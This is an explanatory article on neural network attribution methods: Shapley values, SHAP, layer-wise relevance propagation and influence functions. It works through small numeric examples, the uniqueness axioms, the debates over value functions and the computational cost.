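# Shapley values, layer-wise relevance propagation and influence functions as explanations of neural networks

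## What do Shapley values, relevance propagation and influence functions each explain?

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of numbers that assigns credit for one of a model's outputs to the parts of an input or to examples in the model's training data. People want attributions because listing the millions of multiplications behind a neural network's prediction does little to explain it. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation are feature attribution methods, which credit the features of one input, such as pixels, words or table columns. Influence functions are a training data attribution method, which credits the examples the model learned from.

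*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one mix, the network predicts low strength. An engineer might ask why, and the question can mean at least three things.

- How much did each feature (the cement, the water, the age) add to the prediction, compared with its absence? Shapley values are an answer to this.
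- How does the output divide when it passes back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it sits on the inputs? Layer-wise relevance propagation is a procedure for dividing it.
- How would the prediction change if one of the concrete samples in the training data had counted for less? Influence functions give an estimate.

In their feature attribution for this mix, Samek and colleagues report that the low cement content and below-average age contributed to the low prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. A training data attribution for the same prediction would instead list other concrete samples, each with a score.

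The methods differ so much partly because they come from different fields. Lloyd Shapley developed his value in the early 1950s for cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together might split it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, later built their widely used SHAP method on it. Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few bad data points can distort an estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, show that this can happen even in the simplest models. When they add a single outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2 to data from the line y = 2x, the fitted line shifts so far that it predicts every point badly. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied such effects through what is essentially the first derivative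 of an estimator. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to neural networks, and most modern methods of training data attribution still rely on it, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). Relevance propagation has the shortest history. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised it to find which pixels count for or against an image classifier's decision.

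### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the inputs are 2, −1 and 3 and the weights are −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sum is −2.0. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU, this neuron's output, called its activation, would be 0. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between the layers, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of its inputs, which could be explained without special methods.

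The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a further step turns into a probability. Explanations are usually of the logit. For example, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the model as a function from d features to the logit of one chosen class. Each class then has its own attribution for the same input. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies relevance propagation separately to each class, so a word can count for one topic and against another.

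The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

output = h1 + h2

At the input (2, 1), h1 is ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 is ReLU(3) = 3, so the output is 4.

Both sums are positive here, so neither ReLU changes anything. While they stay positive, the output is (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 2·x1, so small changes in x2 have no effect. For example, raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 lowers h1 to 0.5 and raises h2 to 3.5, and the output is still 4. Larger changes can affect the output. At x2 = 3, the sum x1 − x2 is −1, ReLU cuts it to 0, h2 is 5, and the output is 5.

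### Gradients and Taylor expansion

The gradient of the output is the list of its derivatives, one for each feature. For the small network at (2, 1) it is (2, 0), which means the output rises by 2 for each unit of x1 and does not change with x2. Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass through a network yields all of them. But *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) argues that a gradient measures how the function varies, which doesn't explain why this input got this output. For example, at (20, 1) the small network's output is 40, ten times its output at (2, 1), but the gradient is still (2, 0). The zero for x2 also doesn't settle whether x2 deserves a share of the output of 4 at (2, 1). The answer depends on how a share is defined, and Shapley values and relevance propagation define it differently.

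To get from slopes to shares of an output, one needs a starting point and a distance. First-order Taylor expansion supplies both. It replaces a curve by its tangent line at some chosen point. Take f(x) = x² − 4, which is zero at x = 2 and has slope 4 there. The expansion around 2 is

f(x) ≈ f(2) + 4·(x − 2) = 4·(x − 2).

At x = 2.1 the line gives 0.4, and the true value is 0.41. At x = 3 it gives 4, and the true value is 5. The difference is the remainder, which here equals (x − 2)² and grows as x moves away from 2.

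With d features, the tangent line becomes a sum of d terms. Each term is the slope for one feature at the chosen point, multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its value at that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, the point is called a root point. The terms then add up to the output, apart from the remainder, and each is a natural candidate for its feature's credit. Samek and colleagues point out that a feature scores highly only if its value differs from its value at the root point and the output is sensitive to it. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky untouched, so that only the building's pixels differ.

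For the small network, the expansion is exact when both points lie in the region where the output equals 2·x1, because the function is linear there. Errors arise when the step between the points crosses a kink, and a large network has many kinks.

### Where the weights come from

So far the weights have been given. In practice they come out of training. A loss function measures how bad the network's prediction is for one example, and training adjusts the weights, over many rounds, to bring down the average loss over all n training examples. Each round uses another gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights. (The gradient in the previous section was that of the output with respect to the features. Both kinds turn up constantly, and it helps to keep an eye on which one is meant.)

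The network's final weights therefore depend on every training example and on how heavily each one counted in the average. Koh and Liang differentiate these weights with respect to how heavily a single example counts, then use the result to estimate the change in the loss on the input of interest. This is again a first-order approximation, applied to the training set instead of the input. The calculation also needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's weights, because the curvature of the loss determines how far the final weights move when one example counts slightly more or less.

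Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that feature attribution and training data attribution differ mainly in perspective. Both fields rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. This seems right as a description of their methods, but the resulting scores have different meanings.

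### What each method returns, and what it needs

Shapley values and relevance propagation give one score to each of the d features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for the image network VGG-16, gets 50,176 scores if every pixel counts as a feature. Influence functions give one score to each of the n training examples. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, on images of handwritten digits, n was 55,000.

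Each feature's score is meant to be its share of the output, so the scores should add up to the output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline, a reference input that represents "nothing there". This property is called completeness, or efficiency in the literature on Shapley values and conservation in the literature on relevance propagation. It is a weak requirement on its own. Montavon and colleagues note that a method could satisfy it by assigning the entire output to the first pixel of every image.

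Each influence score is a rate of change, usually of the loss on one test example, and the n scores need not add up to the prediction. The meaning of a score's sign varies between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example. Koh and Liang's formula gives the change in loss when a training example is given more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score.

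The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. Shapley values need only the model's outputs for many versions of the input, with some features present and others absent, so an outsider can estimate them for a model behind a web service. The outsider must supply a value function, which defines the model's output when only some of the features are present. Most networks cannot take an input with missing features, so the missing values have to be replaced, for example with zeros, the average over the data, or a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey regard this as often the most consequential choice in the procedure, and they conclude more generally that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

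Relevance propagation requires access to the network's layers, weights and activations for the input being explained. It works best when the layers follow a standard pattern, but it is fast. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues obtained about 204 explanations per second with relevance propagation, compared with 2.4 per second by covering one patch of the image at a time. Computing Shapley values requires many more combinations of covered patches than this one-at-a-time method.

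Of the three methods, influence functions need the most information: the weights, the training data, and the gradients and second derivatives of the loss. Koh and Liang showed how to avoid writing out the full matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would be infeasible for a network with millions of weights. But the training data are still required, and someone who downloads a finished model does not normally get them.

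### Removing an input and retraining without an example

Each kind of attribution is based on a simple experiment. For features, the experiment is to delete or mask one part of the input, run the model again with the same weights, and record the change in output. An early version covered parts of an image with grey squares. Each feature requires one extra run.

For training examples, the experiment is leave-one-out retraining. One removes an example, retrains the model on the remaining n − 1, and compares the two models on the input of interest. The input stays the same, but the model's weights change. Scoring every example this way requires training n more models, which is prohibitively slow, so Koh and Liang developed an approximation. They treat removing an example as reducing its weight in the training loss by 1/n, and multiply the derivative with respect to that weight by this small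 change to predict the result of retraining. Whether the prediction is accurate for a deep network is an empirical question.

A single training example out of millions usually makes no difference, at least to the model's overall behaviour, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) acknowledges. But a few training examples, often ones that resemble the input, can have a visible effect on particular predictions. A training example's score applies to only one training set-up because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, its influence also depends on the rest of the training set, the training algorithm and even the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run.

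The term "Shapley values" can refer to different experiments, because Shapley's formula can divide credit among players of any kind. *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, a chapter from a Princeton course, treats the pixels of an image as the players in one case and the human annotators who supplied the training data in another, where the Shapley values are their fair payment. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that credits features but retrains the model for every subset of them. Below, "Shapley values" means scores for the features of one input, with the model unchanged, unless the text mentions training data.

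### Credit within a model and causes in the world

An attribution describes a model. The network in the concrete example predicted low strength partly because the figure for cement was low, but one would have to mix a batch with more cement to find out whether it would be stronger. Samek and colleagues suggest that an explanation could hint at adjustments to a material, but such adjustments directly improve the predicted score, not necessarily the material. Sarpong and Commey write that most feature attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose. They add that researchers rarely state these assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even more rarely.

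People sometimes use attributions to find differences between what a model relies on and what matters in the world. Samek and colleagues mention networks that diagnose disease from tissue images and may rely on image flaws that happen to correlate with the disease in the training set. An attribution that gives such a flaw the highest scores can still be faithful, meaning that it matches how the network's output changes when someone alters the credited parts. But the flaw doesn't cause the disease, so a doctor who took the scores as medical evidence would be misled.

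Leave-one-out retraining is a real intervention, but its effect is on the model. If a laboratory recorded a sample's strength wrongly, that sample may well get a large influence score for the engineer's mix. The score would be correct, but it would reflect the recording error rather than a property of concrete.

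## How does a Shapley value divide a prediction among input features?

Shapley's rule treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. At the start, every feature is absent and a stand-in takes the place of its value. When a feature joins, its true value replaces the stand-in, and the feature is credited with the resulting change in the output. This change can depend on which features joined earlier, so Shapley's rule averages it over every possible order.

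Let v(S) be the value function: the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features there are d! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = (1/d!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that join before i in that order. Many orders share the same S, so one can also sum over sets and give each set the weight |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for the two together.

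### The small network with two baselines

The small network from the previous section has an output of 4 at (2, 1). Take (0, 0) as the baseline, so that an absent feature has the value 0. The four possible sets of features then give these outputs:

- neither feature: f(0, 0) = 0
- x1 only: f(2, 0) = 4
- x2 only: f(0, 1) = 1
- both: f(2, 1) = 4

If x1 is added first, it gets 4 and x2 gets 0. If x2 is added first, it gets 1 and x1 gets the remaining 3. The averages are 3.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which add up to the output, 4.

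The gradient at (2, 1) was zero for x2, but x2 still gets 0.5. All of that comes from the second order, in which x2 is added while x1 is still 0, and raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. So x2 gets credit for its effect at another input, one where x1 is 0. Whether it should is a fair question, and much of the dispute over Shapley values is about some version of it.

If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, the outputs become 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the scores are (2, 0) in either order. They add up to 2, the difference between the output of 4 and the baseline output of 2. Here x2 has the same value in the input as in the baseline, so its score would be 0 for any network. Neither pair of scores is the single correct one, because the first pair divides the difference between 4 and 0, while the second divides the difference between 4 and 2.

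### Four axioms and what uniqueness means

The usual justification for averaging over the orders is a theorem that Shapley values are the only rule satisfying a set of four axioms for every value function.

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** if two features always make the same difference when they join the same set, they get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes v gets 0. (Some papers call this the dummy axiom.)
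- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

The small network with baseline (0, 0) shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. Its value function is the sum of three simpler games. The first has value 4 whenever x1 is present, the second has value 1 whenever x2 is present, and the third has value −1 when both are present. In the first game x2 is a null player, so x1 gets the whole 4. Likewise, x2 gets the whole 1 in the second. In the third the two features are symmetric, so each gets −0.5. By additivity, x1 gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and x2 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every value function can be split into games of this kind after subtracting its value for the empty set.

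Dropping any one of the axioms allows other rules. Always using the order x1, x2 would give (4, 0) and violate only symmetry. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that gives null players nothing and everyone else an equal share, which violates only additivity. For the small network, this rule would give (2, 2).

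### From games to predictions: SHAP

Lundberg and Lee applied the theorem to machine learning. They noted that six existing methods, including relevance propagation, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature that is present, with a total meant to match the output. They then argued that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with three properties. The first, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency. The second, missingness, means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of 0. The third, consistency, means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set of features as it did before, its score must not fall.

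Lundberg and Lee's proof built on a 1985 result by Young, and they argued that one of Young's axioms, symmetry, was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For the product x1·x2·x3, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline close to 0, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Crediting the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three of their properties, but gives all the credit to the last feature. Restoring the symmetry axiom fixes the proof.

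A harder problem is that the theorem starts from a value function and does not say which one to use. In a game, v(S) is what the players in S could earn together. A model has no such number, so someone has to invent it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional average, the model's expected output once one knows the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

This average is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using a different value function. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, therefore doesn't estimate the quantity given in the definition.

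### Three ways to leave a feature out

Researchers mostly use three kinds of value function:

- **Fixed baseline:** absent features take their values from one reference input, as in the two calculations above.
- **Marginal, or interventional:** absent features take their values from random data points, regardless of the features that are present, and one averages the outputs.
- **Conditional:** absent features take their values only from data points that agree with the features that are present.

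A fixed baseline is easy to understand but hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of all zeros can give counterintuitive scores, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, zero is not a sensible stand-in for a missing height or weight. Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. If a bank turns down a loan applicant, it could pick a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age would then get a score of 0, like x2 with the baseline (1, 1), and the explanation would cover only things the applicant can change.

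The marginal version uses many baselines instead of one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the marginal scores equal the average of the fixed-baseline scores over the background data. If the background data for the small network were only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the marginal scores would be (2.75, 0.25), halfway between the two earlier pairs of scores.

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent but can differ a lot when they are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it never uses x2. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5.

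In the conditional version, knowing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is 1, so v({x2}) is already 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives scores of (0.25, 0.25), so x2 gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. In the marginal version, adding x2 changes nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0).

That looks like a clear win for the marginal version. But to get those scores one has to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This is harmless for f = x1. It matters for other models that give exactly the same outputs on all real data:

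| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) | Marginal scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| x1 + 9·x1·(1 − x2) | 10 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (2.75, −2.25) |

The conditional scores are the same in every row because they depend only on the models' outputs for inputs that occur. The marginal scores show which inputs each model uses. In the last row they also reflect the model's unusual output at (1, 0), which outweighs everything else even though that input never occurs.

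### Can one of the versions be the right one?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that, given this variety, the uniqueness theorem is no reason to trust any particular set of scores. They also tested the conditional version on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Their linear model used only three of the features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Worse, if each of a patient's feature values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on what counts as nearby.

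Their own proposal is the fixed-baseline version, for which they prove a separate uniqueness theorem. Its axioms apply to the model itself, not only to the value function, and two of them are new. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The theorem determines the formula for a given baseline but not which baseline to use.

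Janzing and colleagues reply that the marginal version is the right one when the goal is to explain the model. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world outside. To find the effect of one input, one sets it and leaves the others alone. Setting x1 to 1 in the model does not change x2, even if the two always go together in nature, so the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution. The conditional version mixes the effect of x1 with the information x1 carries about the other features.

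Janzing and colleagues also explain how a feature that the model never uses can get credit without breaking the null-player axiom. The axiom applies to the value function, which x2 does change in the conditional version, even though it doesn't change the model. Sundararajan and Najmi also complain that for f = x1 + x2, two equal inputs can get unequal scores if the features have different averages. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, since the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

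Some researchers still defend the conditional version. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument by Aas and colleagues that it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard, sets the marginal version aside, and estimates the conditional averages with networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the properties behind the uniqueness theorem carry over to the conditional version only when features are independent, in which case the two versions give the same values.

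Part of this dispute is about which question to ask. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model discriminates by race, and the model never receives race but does receive postcodes that reveal it. If race is among the features to be scored, conditional scores can pick up its indirect influence, while marginal scores for race will always be 0. If the auditor instead wants to know whether the program reads a given column, the marginal scores are correct and the conditional ones are misleading. The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues seems convincing for the second question, but the first is still legitimate.

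### Value functions that stay near the data

The marginal version's weakness is that it relies on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third with a random value almost always breaks that rule, and the model has learned little about such inputs from training. Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this weakness to hide bias. They built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP uses, so the scores make the models look fair.

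In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show that the conditional version is also open to such manipulation, because changes to a model's behaviour on rare inputs can alter its scores. They also examine a popular shortcut, which trains a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. They prove that if this network fits the training data as well as possible, it reproduces the averages over matching data points, and therefore the same scores that Sundararajan and Najmi criticised. Sampling directly from the conditional distribution avoids this but takes roughly 10 to 100 runs of the model for each set of features.

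Their alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley, uses a value function that depends on both the model's output and how likely an input is. They prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a new list of axioms, and that it resists manipulation on unlikely inputs. However, it doesn't satisfy some of the axioms in Sundararajan and Najmi's list. There are now several uniqueness theorems, each for a different method, so the choice of method depends on which axioms one accepts.

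Realistic replacements can also make the scores for text less accurate. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a language model, BERT, that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When Lu filled in missing words with a conditional method, the scores often misplaced "plot" and "but" relative to a reference ranking, and random replacements did no better. This is partly because a plausible substitute has its own effect on the prediction. BERT gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but changing "plot" to "practice" raised it to 0.51. Lu recommends replacements that carry no information about the label. The reference ranking in this example came from candidates that researchers proposed, so it is less reliable than one calculated from a known formula.

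### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a value function. One is that the scores depend on which features count as players. Suppose A and B are independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is A·B. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.75, and each feature gets 0.375. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The conditional scores become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. The predictions haven't changed, but A gets more credit than before, and B and C together get less than B got alone.

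One reply is to use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If C is a copy made from B, then B always joins before C, and C gets nothing. In the example, B's score rises to 0.333 but A's stays at 0.417, so C loses its credit without the original scores being fully restored. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) similarly argues that when one feature fully determines another, ordinary Shapley values may give both the same score even though the first is intuitively more relevant. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and instead changes the value function so that setting a feature also affects whatever it causes. The method can then separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect one. Both approaches need facts about the world that the model does not contain, and Kumar and colleagues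 consider the sensitivity of asymmetric values to such knowledge a serious limitation.

Another objection is to the additivity axiom. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which most people would accept. The result is less appealing for products. If f = x1·x2 and the features are independent with average 0, the output at (10, 0.1) is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, despite the hundredfold difference in size. Kumar and colleagues find this uninformative, but setting either feature to its average would bring the output to 0, so the two are equally indispensable relative to that starting point. The gradient instead measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and it is 0.1 for x1 and 10 for x2.

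People often want an explanation to show how they could change a prediction, and Kumar and colleagues' criticism of Shapley values is stronger on this point. In one example, a person's score is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower their score. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent and still used them to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell whether predictions were correct.

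They also argue that people prefer to name necessary causes instead of dividing credit. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because neither mutation is needed if the other is present. For a beetle with both mutations, and a baseline in which the temperature and both mutations are absent, Shapley values give 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This ranks the temperature first, as people do, although a person would not explain it in fractions.

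### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, whose background is in logic and formal proof, strongly criticize Shapley values in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing the values of those features guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

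A later paper, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has an example with just two features, each 0 or 1. The model's output is −0.5 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (0, 1), and 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The input to explain is (1, 1). As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 and x2 makes no difference, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

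- neither feature known: 0.75
- x1 = 1: 1
- x2 = 1: 1.25
- both known: 1

x1 adds 0.25 if it joins first and takes away 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0. By the same calculation x2 gets 0.25, so all the credit goes to the irrelevant feature. The marginal and conditional versions both give this result because the features here are independent. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) still gives the irrelevant feature more credit, with 1 for x2 and 0.5 for x1.

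Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all for at least one input. They found the first problem in 105,184 of 1,048,544 individual predictions, or about one in ten. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same problem. Trained networks may not resemble random truth tables, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

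The arithmetic is correct, but it is debatable whether it refutes anything. In the two-feature example, the 0 for x1 is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, so it does not mean that x1 has no effect. The null-player axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect gets 0, but not that a feature that gets 0 has no effect. And x2 does affect the model, though only when x1 is 0. Similarly, in the small network, if x2 can only range from −2 to 2, then x1 = 2 guarantees an output of 4, so x2 is logically irrelevant. With the baseline (0, 0), x2 still gets 0.5 because it affects the output when x1 is 0. Shapley values explain the difference from a reference, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees this output. Still, the examples are a fair warning to the many people who read a SHAP score of 0 as "this feature didn't matter".

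The critics now attribute the fault to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025). *The Explanation Game* proposes a new value function, in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. This gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 in the two-feature example, and also in the small network when x2 is between −2 and 2. If x2 can go as high as 3, where the output is 5, fixing x1 alone no longer guarantees the output, and both scores become 0.5. The scores therefore still depend on an assumption about which other inputs are possible.

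The new scores always score irrelevant features correctly, and they work for class labels such as "cat" and "dog", which cannot be averaged. The usual practice of explaining a logit also avoids the averaging problem. But the new scores add up to 1 instead of to the output, and they are never negative, so they cannot show that one feature raised the prediction while another lowered it.

They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that related scores, which count the smallest sufficient sets of each size, are intractable for almost any interesting kind of classifier. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which makes it much weaker. They compared the resulting rankings with those of the SHAP software on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top few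 features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the iris result. The low figures show that the choice of value function can change the ranking completely, but they don't show which ranking is more useful.

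## How are Shapley values computed for a neural network?

Computing exact Shapley values for the small network took four runs, one for each set of present features. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so d features require 2^d runs. That is about a million runs for 20 features, and a 15,105-digit number of runs for the 50,176 pixels of a VGG-16 image. If the value function averages over 100 background examples, each set requires 100 runs instead of one. Researchers often use patches of an image as features instead of single pixels, but even an 8 by 8 grid of patches has 2^64 sets, or more than 10^19.

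### How hard is exact computation?

Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly for some models. A linear model's marginal scores follow directly from its coefficients, and decision trees have fast exact algorithms for at least the fixed-baseline and marginal versions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conditional version can be NP-hard for the same trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

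*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that Shapley values are hard to compute even for neural networks with one hidden layer and two-valued weights. The proof uses a network that outputs 1 if its yes-or-no inputs satisfy a logical formula, and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, the network's average output is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values add up to the output minus this average, so anyone who could compute them quickly could also count the formula's solutions quickly, which no known method does for all formulas.

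This argument fails for a fixed baseline, where the scores add up to the difference between only two outputs. Marzouk and colleagues instead use weighted voting, where it is hard to determine whether a given voter can ever change the result. They construct a network that reproduces the vote, so the voter's Shapley value would show whether that voter can.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values can also depend on which output is explained. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that they are hard to compute for the probability that a logistic regression outputs. The logit, which the model converts to that probability in its last step, is linear in the inputs, so its marginal Shapley values are as easy to compute as those of any linear model.

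These results are about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the network's output for whole groups of feature sets at once, and splits a group only when its bounds are too loose. In the small network, x2 always contributes between 0 and 1, so its score must also be in that range. Splitting the sets by whether x1 is present gives contributions of exactly 0 and 1, each with weight 1/2, so the score is 0.5.

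This method found the exact scores in 34 seconds for a network that classifies handwritten digits, using an 8 by 8 grid of patches and a baseline of zero. It could skip most of the 2^64 sets because the output was constant across many of them. On tabular data, the standard program for exact values ran out of memory beyond 20 features, while the new method handled up to 25. It also found bounds to within 10% of the output for one network with 60 features. But it failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer features, so most users still need approximations.

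### Sampling random orders

The simplest approximation averages over a random sample of orders instead of all d! of them. With a fixed baseline, adding the features in one order takes d + 1 runs of the network and gives a contribution for every feature. The contributions from each order add up to the total difference in output, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even if one samples only a few orders.

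In the small network, x2 contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other. The average over n random orders has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many orders. Following each sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation, because a feature that joins early in one order joins late in the other. For two features, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values.

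Sampling can still be slow with many features. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) used sampling to score the 784 pixels of 50 digit images, which took about 6 million evaluations and four hours.

### Kernel SHAP as a weighted regression

Kernel SHAP gets the same values by fitting a straight-line model. For each set S of present features, the fitted model predicts the output as φ(0) plus the scores of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values if one minimises the squared errors with these weights:

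w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, so the fit must match the output exactly at both the baseline and the input.

For the small network, this means that φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) + φ(2) = 4. The two remaining sets each have weight 1/2, so the quantity to minimise is

½·(4 − φ(1))² + ½·(1 − φ(2))².

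Replacing φ(2) with 4 − φ(1) gives a minimum at φ(1) = 3.5, and therefore φ(2) = 0.5.

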